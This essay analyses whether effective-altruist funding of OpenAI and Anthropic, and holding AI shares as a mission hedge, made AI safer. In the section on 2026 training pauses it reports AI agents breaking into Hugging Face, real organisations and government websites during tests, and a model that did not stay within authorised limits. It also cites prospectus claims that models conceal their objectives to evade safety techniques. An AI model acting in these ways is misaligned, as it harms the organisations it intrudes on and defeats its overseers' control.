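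Defenders point out that the grant was small compared with OpenAI's later funding. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, and $30 million is less than a quarter of 1 per cent of that. But a young organisation can depend on a grant that would be trivial to it five years later. Musk donated $38 million in OpenAI's early years, according to the same article, so Open Philanthropy gave nearly 80 per cent as much as the best-known founder. Hoffman, however, put the grant at only 3 per cent of OpenAI's eventual endowment, assuming that it would raise about $1 billion. One of his readers replied that donors had only pledged that money, and that OpenAI might have had much less in the bank.

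The difference matters because research on new kinds of model is unpredictable. Suppose that each large experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough that would attract big investors. If OpenAI had no other money, the grant would pay for 30 experiments, and the chance of at least one breakthrough would be

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

If OpenAI already had $200 million to spend, the grant would raise its chance of success only from about 87 to 90 per cent. Real experiments don't have fixed odds, but it's still true that the less cash OpenAI had, the more the grant could have sped it up.

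Defenders also think OpenAI would probably have raised the money elsewhere. It had famous founders and strong researchers, so it could probably have asked its other donors for more or turned to investors sooner. If it would have turned to investors, the grant may have delayed the for-profit arm, which is the opposite of the effect critics describe. This is plausible, but investors might have asked for more control or a faster path to revenue. A donor that wanted neither would still have left OpenAI freer to pursue expensive research.

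My best reading of these figures would be a guess without OpenAI's accounts for 2017 to 2019.

### What the endorsement was worth

Hoffman objected to the grant whether or not the $30 million mattered to OpenAI, though he thought the money was the less important part of the deal. If it meant little to OpenAI, he reasoned, OpenAI must have wanted something else in exchange for the board seat, most likely Open Philanthropy's approval. People deciding where to work or donate would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of AI safety grants and conclude that OpenAI was good for safety. If the money did mean a lot to OpenAI, the grant had helped to expand an organisation that he thought was making AI more dangerous.

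Hoffman's readers offered more innocent explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice enough to offer him a board seat without a donation, and asked for one only to make it easier to refuse other groups. Hoffman accepted that most of this was probably true, but still thought that public support was part of what OpenAI gained. The readers also doubted that OpenAI needed this support, since it was already attracting the talent it wanted. Young organisations often give major backers a board seat, so the offer isn't strong evidence that OpenAI wanted something unstated in return.

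There is some evidence that the wider movement's approval mattered later. Hao describes how effective altruist and AI safety forums encouraged people to take jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind to influence them from within. The grant may have made OpenAI seem a more respectable choice, although many of these people would surely have gone there anyway. Their work could easily have had a larger effect, good or bad, than the $30 million, because skilled researchers were scarcer than cash once Microsoft had invested.

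Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his fears stayed away from AI companies. The interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, also notes that he has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife. His argument is about the industry in 2025, when many companies were competing, and it is weaker for 2017, when Open Philanthropy could name only two organisations that clearly met its description.

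### What remains private

Most of the missing evidence is about what happened in OpenAI's boardroom. In *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a New York Times report that the researchers who later founded Anthropic first asked the board to push Altman out, and left when they failed. Karnofsky was almost certainly still a director at the time. He might have supported them, opposed them or stood aside because of his family ties, and each possibility would lead to a different view of how useful his board seat was.

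Board minutes might settle that question and show whether he asked for changes to the 2019 restructuring. They would be less useful for assessing his weekly visits, when a conversation could have changed a research plan without leaving any record. Even complete minutes couldn't show how the board would have acted if someone else had held his seat.

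## Does backing a safety-minded AI developer change the outcome, and for better or worse?

Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in 2017 to influence an existing developer. The donors who backed Anthropic four years later were helping to start a new one. They expected its founders, who already shared their fears about advanced AI, to build the technology more carefully than competitors would.

Whether effective altruists did any good by funding Anthropic depends on how much their money changed what the company could do or chose to do, and on whether that change made a disaster less likely. Investors whose money made no difference deserve neither credit nor blame for what the company did afterwards.

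### How much one investor adds

Suppose a developer is raising $100 million and a safety-minded donor supplies $20 million of it. The founders are well known, so there is a 90 per cent chance that other investors would have filled the gap on similar terms. The expected extra capital is

$20 million × (1 − 0.9) = $2 million.

The donor has paid for 20% of the round but has made it only 2% larger on average. If the investment matters much, it must be for some other reason. The company may take the donor's advice, researchers may join because they trust the donor's judgement, or the endorsement may win over regulators and customers.

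A donor who leads the round adds more expected capital, because the lead investor negotiates the price and other investors often wait for it to commit. If a $100 million round has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing without this donor, the expected extra capital is $10 million.

The donor also displaces money from other investors, $18 million on average in the first example, who may still want to own part of an AI company. If they put a quarter of that money into rival developers, the rivals receive $4.5 million, more than twice what the donor added to the favoured company. But the rivals may also have more willing investors than they need, in which case this money displaces other investors' money in turn and hardly anything changes.

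Donors who each calculate only their own effect can underestimate their combined effect. Suppose five worried donors supply $20 million each and make up the entire round. Each calculates that they add an expected $2 million, because commercial investors would readily replace a single donor, and these estimates total $10 million. But those investors might hesitate to replace all five. If the chance of finding the full $100 million elsewhere is only 60 per cent, and the round otherwise fails, the five donors together add an expected $40 million.

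Research on impact investing, which aims to do good as well as earn a return, supports this caution. Brest and Born (2013), in *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?*, distinguish the good a company does from the good an investor does by funding it. They think investors are most likely to add something in private markets, where ordinary investors may overlook a company because it is too small, remote or little known. They see little chance that one buyer's money matters in large public markets. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, found that when ethical investors refuse to hold a company's shares, others buy them at nearly the same price, so the company's cost of raising money hardly changes. They recommend holding the shares and using the votes.

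A startup founded by famous AI researchers is a poor candidate for additionality because it is well known, even though it is private. A listed developer is a worse candidate. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company will sell new shares when it lists, but it will receive nothing from the shares that some existing shareholders will sell. After the listing, almost everyone who buys Anthropic shares on the exchange will be paying a previous owner. These buyers will also have little influence through voting, because a single share held by the founders' company will carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters.

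### Who paid for Anthropic's start

Jaan Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. Tallinn later led Anthropic's first big funding round, the $124 million Series A of 2021, in which Dustin Moskovitz also invested.

The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million. *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Sam Bankman-Fried led it. Macroscopic Ventures also took part. FTX put in about $500 million for non-voting shares, roughly 86 per cent of the round and four times the whole Series A.

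When FTX collapsed, its Anthropic shares passed to a bankruptcy trustee, who first tried to sell them, then decided to wait, hoping a higher price would repay more of FTX's victims. The largest stake bought with money linked to effective altruism was therefore controlled by someone whose job was to raise cash for creditors, though fortunately for Anthropic, the shares carried no votes.

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in all by the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus in his newsletter, thezvi. The Series A was less than 0.1 per cent of that total, and the first two rounds together were about 0.5 per cent. But early money can matter far more than its share of the later total, as with the OpenAI grant. Google's $300 million investment, which Semafor mentions, is better evidence that others were willing to invest, although it came after ChatGPT had made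 investors keen on AI.

The 2022 round came before ChatGPT, when few investors would have put $500 million into a company with nothing to sell, so FTX's money was probably harder to replace than Tallinn's. If so, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had more effect on Anthropic's resources than any other early backer. He was later convicted of fraud, and his investment gave him no formal say in how the company used those resources.

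### Tallinn's plan to displace indifferent money

By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups. He told Semafor that he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". He reasoned that if a company is going to raise the money anyway, its owners might as well be people who worry about the danger.

This strategy can work even if the investor only displaces another and leaves the company with roughly the same amount of money, but the benefit then has to come from how the new owner behaves. For example, an owner worried about safety might support managers who want to delay a profitable product for another month of tests, whereas an ordinary investor would press them to release it.

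The trouble is that such owners rarely keep much of a fast-growing company. Suppose that they hold 25 per cent after the first round and the company then sells a tenth of itself to new investors in each of eight later rounds. If they buy no more, their share falls to

25 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 11 per cent.

A takeover can end a funder's influence. Jaan Tallinn was an early funder of DeepMind and sat on its board, but Google bought the company in 2014.

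He didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his worries well. He had doubts about the company from the beginning. He was glad to see a developer that focused on safety, but recognised that a new competitor could speed up everyone else.

The best public test of Tallinn's influence came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he had co-founded, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. Anthropic didn't sign it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn was disappointed in Anthropic and the other developers he had funded. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, because people who were worried in private avoided any public step that would address the problem.

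He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than the other developers he had seen, and he credited it with holding back its chatbot, Claude, while it dealt with safety concerns. But he was no longer sure anyone should be doing such work, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

Anthropic's decision not to sign one letter is weak evidence about how much influence its investors have. A company can refuse a petition and still listen to its investors about hiring or release dates, and outsiders would seldom hear about it. Tallinn would have hoped for the delay to Claude, but Anthropic's founders were already inclined to be cautious, and there is no sign that he asked for it. The one time he and the company are known to have disagreed about slowing down, the company kept to its plans.

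### Would someone else have funded Anthropic?

In 2025 a critic of Anthropic's early backers argued that the company would have had a harder time starting without them, and Tallinn replied publicly. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that in most alternative histories he could imagine, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start, perhaps at a better price for the founders. He thought the founders chose investors like him and Moskovitz because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early plans. The critic came to think that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

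Tallinn conceded that being able to point to safety-minded investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, though he wasn't sure. The risk of seeming to approve of the company had also made him hesitate before investing. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, gave the same risk as one of his main reasons for turning down a chance to invest, along with the fear that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour. When Tallinn imagined a world in which he had also declined, it didn't seem obviously better to him.

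If Tallinn is right that the same money would have come from somewhere else, he did little to speed up AI, but he also can't claim that Anthropic's safety research exists because of him. His investment may still have made hiring easier and given the founders some freedom from venture capital in their first year or two. It also brought gains he can give away, which is a separate argument for buying shares.

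Tallinn also admitted that it was fair to judge his choice as a policy that others in his position might share, which is the problem of the five donors above. He may be right that Anthropic could have replaced him, but we can't infer from that what would have happened if Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the other sympathetic investors had also refused and told researchers why.

The critic suggested that investors with doubts should publish them before they invest. Engineers considering a job could then make up their own minds, and outsiders could hold the executives accountable on specific worries. Publishing the doubts would take the investor very little effort and make the investment look less like an unqualified endorsement. However, founders with plenty of offers may choose a quieter investor.

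### Why the direction matters even when the effect is small

Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Suppose that the chance would be 20 per cent without Anthropic and is 19 per cent with it. The donor who added 2 per cent to the round might claim 2 per cent of the improvement, which is 0.02 of a percentage point. In a world of eight billion people, that is worth

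0.0002 × 8 billion = 1.6 million lives

on average. If Anthropic instead raises the chance to 21 per cent, the donor's money has cost as many.

Nobody can measure a one-point change in such a risk, and a company's effect won't be exactly proportional to its capital. But a donor who believes anything like these figures can't ignore whether the company raises or lowers the risk just because other investors would probably have funded it instead.

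### The case for another careful developer

The best argument for backing Anthropic is that some safety research needs the most capable models. Researchers can't study how a model hides its aims if the model is too weak to hide anything. According to Nolan, Anthropic reports in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. A university team with last year's model might not have seen this.

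A careful developer can also show its competitors that a precaution is practical. Executives can easily dismiss an outsider who tells them to let independent testers in, but it is harder to dismiss the idea when a rival with similar products has done it. Legislators may also listen more closely to a company that asks for limits on its own business, and Anthropic supported government oversight of AI early on.

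Supporters can also argue that the founders would very likely have kept working on AI even if nobody had funded them. According to Semafor's sources, Amodei had been a key figure at OpenAI in developing the large language models that led to ChatGPT. If he and his colleagues had stayed there, they would probably have kept building more powerful models under managers they trusted less.

Critics reply that researchers could study the best models without another company to build them, if the existing developers gave them access. They add that having the models in-house doesn't guarantee good research. Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. Its models also do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and a misaligned model could undermine that work.

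As for regulation, not everyone believes that the company's motives are pure. Yang, in *Anthropic: High Computing Costs Are the Main Driver of Its IPO* (2026, in Chinese), reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic's leaders of seeking rules that favour their own company. Nor has the lobbying slowed the industry much so far. Politicians in both American parties now want to slow AI down, but Trump has called the dangers a "hoax", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*

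### The race argument

The main objection to Anthropic is that it gave the other developers one more competitor to fear. Suppose the leading developer is 12 months ahead and is willing to use half of its lead for safety tests, so it can test for six months before release. If a new company then gets to within two months of the leader, the leader can test for only one month. To make up for this, the new company would have to improve safety by more than the five lost months of testing would have.

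But if another company was already two months behind, the leader had only a month for testing even before the newcomer arrived, so the newcomer doesn't reduce that time. The harm therefore depends on how crowded the race was. Open Philanthropy had counted only two clear contenders in 2017, and the field was probably still small when Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A in 2021, so that was the riskiest time to add a competitor. An investor in 2026 adds much less pressure because many companies are close together, but also has less chance of doing good, since Anthropic can now raise billions without any particular backer.

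People who make the race argument also worry about talent. Some researchers would never join an ordinary AI company but might join one with safety-minded backers. If such a researcher would otherwise have taken a university safety post, and the company has them make models more capable, safety research loses someone. Hiring someone who would otherwise have done the same job at OpenAI changes little. The overall effect depends heavily on how many recruits are of each kind, and nobody has published a count.

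Commercial pressure is easier to document. In its latest quarter, Anthropic earned more than 80 per cent of its revenue from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Anthropic therefore can't stop releasing models for half a year without risking most of its income. Since late 2025 it has also promised to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, which it owes regardless of how well its business does. That is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026.

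Public shareholders will add to the pressure. If OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot while Anthropic held back, analysts might call Anthropic slow and too safe even if it had made the right decision, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

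The early backers didn't create all of this pressure, and the founders may have been right that commercial investors would have brought it sooner. But the backers' money helped start a company that would need far more capital than safety-minded donors could supply. To stay at the frontier, Anthropic had to raise money from investors who expected ordinary financial returns.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

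On 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's policy work, and Jack Clark published *When AI builds itself*. They argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that society and alignment research could catch up. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. It also points out that the company had filed for its stock market listing three days before Favaro and Clark's piece came out.

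Favaro and Clark justified this condition by arguing that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it simply let the least cautious developers catch up. A developer that continued while the others paused might take the lead. They compared the problem with nuclear arms treaties and thought it was harder, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo.

Some readers found this too convenient. One replied that Anthropic could take steps towards such an agreement without waiting for others. For instance, it could give outsiders who put up enough money the right to sue if it broke or changed its safety policy within five years. Such a contract wouldn't slow competitors, but it would make it more expensive for Anthropic to abandon its promises.

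Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to letting evaluators in, whatever its competitors did. ANI (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

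This is the best evidence so far that a careful developer can set a standard. A leading rival copied a specific measure within days, and a charity would probably not have gotten the same response from OpenAI. But the rival only made a promise, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller burden on a company than delaying a product. A few days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

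Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it called its most powerful model yet. The release doesn't prove that he was insincere, because he had asked for everyone to slow down and not everyone had. But outsiders can't easily tell a company that would slow down with its rivals from one that only says it would, since both keep releasing models until the others agree.

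### The training pauses

Some developers stopped parts of their work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI (2026) says in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

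Anthropic had accidents too. At the end of July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In a second, broader pause in late September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

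These pauses offer little evidence that other developers follow Anthropic's example. OpenAI first paused in August, before Amodei's essay, and both times it was responding to its own accidents. It also stopped more of its work than Anthropic did, even though safety-minded investors had backed Anthropic and mostly given up on OpenAI. That may only be because OpenAI had worse accidents, so it doesn't show that OpenAI is now the more careful of the two.

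The pauses weaken the claim that a company that stops alone will fall behind. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest training run, and remained one of the leading developers. A company can evidently spend a few weeks repairing safeguards and stay competitive. Nobody has yet tried a voluntary pause of six months or a year, which is closer to what many supporters of a slowdown have in mind.

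There is also some evidence for the race argument. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI over the summer but clearly had the best model after it released Opus 5.5, and would keep that position at least until OpenAI's next models. Favaro and Clark had warned that whoever carries on during a pause may inherit the lead, and Anthropic, OpenAI's careful competitor, carried on while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The timing may well be a coincidence, because companies prepare such releases months ahead. But OpenAI's managers will have noticed that Anthropic gained, and they may be slower to pause next time.

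### What Anthropic tells investors about slowing down alone

On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus Anthropic published in October, the company doesn't intend to pace frontier AI development by itself. It will host the evaluators, but considers the rest of Amodei's plan useful only if the whole industry takes part. Its main business plan is to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Boston 25 News reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* that Anthropic also concedes its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

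A prospectus is a poor guide to a company's intentions, because lawyers include every danger they can think of, partly so that shareholders can't complain later that nobody warned them. Anthropic tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less constrained competitors. This disclosure could even reassure a donor, since it suggests that the company expects to accept some slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal company. It may therefore be more careful than the prospectus suggests.

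Anthropic's argument against slowing down alone is only partly right. If the company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a three-month pause holds the frontier still for that time and leaves the two level. A longer pause doesn't slow the frontier any further and puts Anthropic behind. If the company starts level with a rival, pausing alone doesn't slow the frontier at all. TechCentral.ie notes that no developer has stayed on top for long, and that models anyone can download are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A lone pause could therefore delay the frontier by a few months at most, which would have some value if researchers used the time well, but the company would have to give up its lead.

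Anthropic's supporters say that a careful leader is worth funding because its rivals will copy it, but also that it mustn't slow down alone because its rivals won't follow. These claims fit together awkwardly, but they can both be true if rivals copy easy precautions and ignore burdensome ones. The response to Amodei's essay fits that pattern fairly well. OpenAI matched Anthropic on outside evaluators within days, while its disruptive pauses followed its own accidents. Backing a careful developer may then lead to better testing across the industry, but it is unlikely to bring a long delay unless governments or a binding agreement make the other developers stop too.

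## Should a donor buy shares in AI companies and give away the proceeds?

Jaan Tallinn has described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He thinks Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute do something similar. Critics often ask him why anyone who fears AI would invest in it, and he has given three reasons. Prominent founders have no trouble raising money, so their companies would start without him. The richer he is, the more he can give. And safety work needs his money most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

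The first reason, which concerns additionality, may be weaker than he thinks. Venture capitalists "weren't sold on Anthropic" in 2021, when it had no public product or revenue, according to QOSHE's *Investing Superstar Yasmin Razavi Turned A $75 Million Check* (2026). The second reason applies to any good investment, since a donor who made the same profit from a chain of restaurants could give away just as much. Only the third favors AI shares over another investment with the same expected return.

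### Mission hedging

The third argument is a case of mission hedging, or holding assets that gain value when a donor's cause most needs money. The term comes from *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* by Roth Tran (2017), an economist at the US Federal Reserve. One of her examples is a foundation that fights lung cancer and buys tobacco shares. If people smoke more than expected, the shares rise and the foundation has more money to spend on a bigger problem. The foundation loses money if smoking declines, but it also has less to do.

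In her model, a foundation divides its endowment among several assets. An unpredictable event then changes both the returns on those assets and the amount of harmful activity in the world, and the foundation spends all its money on reducing the harm. The hedge works only if an extra dollar does more good when there is more harm to fight. That could happen because the damage grows faster than the activity, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, or because the remedy works in proportion to the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps more people when there are more smokers.

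For a small shift of money from asset B to asset A, the gain per dollar in her model is

average V × average (A − B) + covariance of V with (A − B).

V is the good that an extra dollar does, and A and B are the returns on the two assets. The first part is the difference in average returns, which any investor looks at. The covariance is positive if A tends to beat B when money does the most good.

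Suppose that AI will advance either fast or slowly, with equal probability. AI shares return 3.5 times the investment in the fast future and 0.5 times in the slow one, while a neutral asset returns 2 times in both. A dollar given to safety work does 3 units of good in the fast future and 1 unit in the slow one. The expected good per dollar invested is

AI shares: ½ × (3.5 × 3) + ½ × (0.5 × 1) = 5.5 units

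neutral asset: ½ × (2 × 3) + ½ × (2 × 1) = 4 units.

Both investments double the donor's money on average, so the first part of Roth Tran's formula is zero and the AI shares' entire advantage of 1.5 units comes from the covariance. An investor who cared only about profit would choose the neutral asset, which has the same average return and no risk. The donor would still do better with the AI shares if they returned a quarter less in each future.

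Some donors instead buy AI shares because they think the stock market underestimates AI. They are betting on higher average returns. If the market is right, that bet fails, but the hedge can still work.

In *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea from foundations to anyone with money or a career to allocate. He thought it might be best used for AI risk, but several readers disagreed.

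### What breaks the result

The next table shows how the expected good per dollar changes when one assumption in the example is different.

| Change to the example | AI shares | Neutral asset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 4 |
| In the fast future, the donor can't sell the shares in time | 0.25 | 4 |
| In the fast future, the first $2 does 3 units per dollar and anything beyond it does 1 | 4 | 4 |
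| The shares follow AI progress only loosely (a correlation of 0.3) | 4.45 | 4 |
| A dollar does 1 unit of good in both futures | 2 | 2 |
| Each dollar invested in AI speeds it up and does 2 units of harm | 3.5 | 4 |

Being unable to sell is by far the biggest problem, because nearly all the good comes from money spent in the fast future. The shares match the neutral asset only if the donor has at least a 71 per cent chance of selling in time. Tallinn calls illiquidity a big constraint on his giving and accepts that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon. Hillebrandt makes the related concession that "you can't short the apocalypse", since an investment that pays off after a catastrophe is no use to anyone.

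Donors may also choose not to sell even when they can. If AI advances quickly, the share price keeps rising, so there is always a financial reason to wait. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suspects that many donors who hold AI shares are already putting off selling. A donor could guard against this by committing to sell a fixed fraction of their shares every year.

The third row covers the case where the best safety projects already have enough money, so extra dollars go to weaker ones. This is more likely when other donors hold the same shares, because they all get rich if those shares rise. Governments might also start paying for safety work once AI looks more alarming. One of Hillebrandt's readers pointed out that when a harmful industry grows, the problem gets bigger but may also become harder to solve or attract more funders, so an extra dollar could do less good.

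Share prices are an imperfect measure of AI progress. A scandal could make AI look more dangerous while pushing AI shares down, or competition could make AI better while keeping profits low. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress*, the most careful attempt to quantify this, estimates that a simple portfolio of AI shares would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. In the example, that reduces the advantage of AI shares from 1.5 units to 0.45. The paper's comparisons usually put the hedge behind a well-diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. A forum reader made a more optimistic estimate by assuming that money is ten times as useful if powerful AI comes soon. On that assumption, the hedge was worth about as much as an extra 2 per cent a year in returns.

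Mission hedging also doesn't help donors whose cause has little to do with AI. A mosquito net protects a child about equally well whether AI advances fast or slowly. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that her approach was "a specific strategy for specific foundations". An effective altruist who plans to give mostly to global health should therefore judge AI shares as an ordinary investment.

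The last row covers the worry that the investment makes AI more dangerous. How much harm the donor can accept depends on how easily the company could have raised the money elsewhere. If it could not have replaced any of the donor's money, 1.5 units of harm per dollar invested would cancel the advantage. If the donor's dollar adds only 10 cents to what the company would have raised anyway, each extra dollar of capital would have to do 15 units of harm to cancel it.

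Roth Tran argues that foundations are usually too small to affect the companies they invest in. She cites a model of polluting firms in which ethical investors had to provide at least 20 per cent of all investment before a firm would clean up. But she was writing about shares in large listed companies, which investors mostly buy from one another. Tallinn led a funding round that paid for Anthropic's first years, so her evidence gives little reason to think his investment had no effect. She suggests that a foundation worried about helping the company could buy shares in a related business that doesn't cause the harm itself, such as a maker of tobacco-related medical devices, though this would probably be a weaker hedge.

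### What the market says Anthropic is worth

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. Reports of the company's value differ widely, mostly because they are based on different share prices and share counts.

WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives about $1.5 trillion. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) uses the opening price. For the close, The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion on existing shares and $1.8 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for instance to its staff. At $83 a share, the fully diluted figure would be

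$1.8 trillion × 83 ÷ 97.17 ≈ $1.5 trillion,

which matches the first report.

By the following Tuesday the price had fallen below $83. The Swedish outlet Dagens PS, in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, put the company's value at just over $1 trillion. That figure probably counts only existing shares, so comparing it with $1.5 trillion would exaggerate the fall. Counting only existing shares, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price and $1.3 trillion at the first close, so the fall from the listing price was probably less than 10 per cent.

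Hedging with AI shares is risky because their price can fall for reasons unrelated to AI progress, as the weeks before Anthropic's listing suggest. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers thought in early October that the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a company briefing and a sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November, they were discussing $1.1–1.3 trillion. Investors had become worried about the cost of data centres and the debt behind them, but their expectations of AI progress had probably not fallen by 40 per cent in five weeks. A donor who needed to sell in November would have had much less to give than one who sold at October's prices, even though the need for safety work was about the same.

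### What donors have pledged, transferred and spent

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. That share is worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to an Associated Press report carried by the US news outlet KSL. This would put their total holding at about $140 billion, slightly less than the nearly $150 billion that Reuters calculated from the company's filing. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value roughly tripled in nine months without the founders promising anything more, and it could fall just as easily.

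The founders' pledges have little legal force. Dagens PS describes them as voluntary and says the founders can withdraw them. If they did, a charity that had hired staff expecting a gift would have to find the money elsewhere. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The founders haven't promised the money to AI safety either. The US Treasury secretary says at least one of them plans to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children. If most of the money goes to causes like that, the gifts may do a great deal of good, but they won't be an example of Tallinn's policy.

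Anthropic itself also promised in October to commit 5 per cent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its shareholders agreed. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $75 billion. The board may add another 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent that Anthropic's value rises above a baseline it hasn't disclosed, according to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. If the baseline is $1 trillion and the company reaches $1.5 trillion, adding the shares would raise the fund's stake from 5 per cent to 7 per cent and its value from $50 billion to $105 billion.

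This makes the fund a stronger hedge than ordinary shares, but probably not a hedge for AI safety. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic will keep its safety research inside the business because the research also has commercial value. Anthropic suggests using the fund for large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose income because of AI. It has ruled out lobbying and political contributions, but hasn't said who will run the fund, who can receive money or when payments will begin.

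Employees can also pledge shares, and Anthropic matches their gifts with shares of its own, which carry no vote while a charity holds them. About half of the staff take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says roughly 20 per cent of its shares will serve the public good once the new fund is included. At a company valuation of $1.5 trillion, those shares would be worth $300 billion, but Dagens PS cites a TechCrunch estimate of $156 billion for the commitments. The two figures must cover different things, and charities have received neither amount.

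Much less money has changed hands. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025, so they have at least given up the right to keep the profits. The Public Benefit Fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, so shares placed in it will still belong to the Anthropic group until the fund pays out to charities. Some employees use donor-advised funds. These gifts are final, but the money may stay in the funds for years before it reaches an operating charity.

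Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. They had an earlier opportunity in February 2026, about five years after the company began, when it let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares for the first time. Had AI become very powerful in 2024 or 2025, most of this wealth would have existed only on paper. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the listing, worth about $1.9 billion at $83 each, but nobody has reported how much of that they will donate or when.

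There is no public total for what people have spent on charity from Anthropic shares. Tallinn's giving offers a partial check on his policy, and up to 2025 his gains from AI had not produced an obvious surge in grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's listed grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, then fell to about $34 million in 2025 while Anthropic's value rose sharply. About half of Tallinn's philanthropy doesn't appear in those lists, so his total giving may have followed a different pattern. He has named the difficulty of selling shares and the price of cryptocurrency as two reasons why the totals vary.

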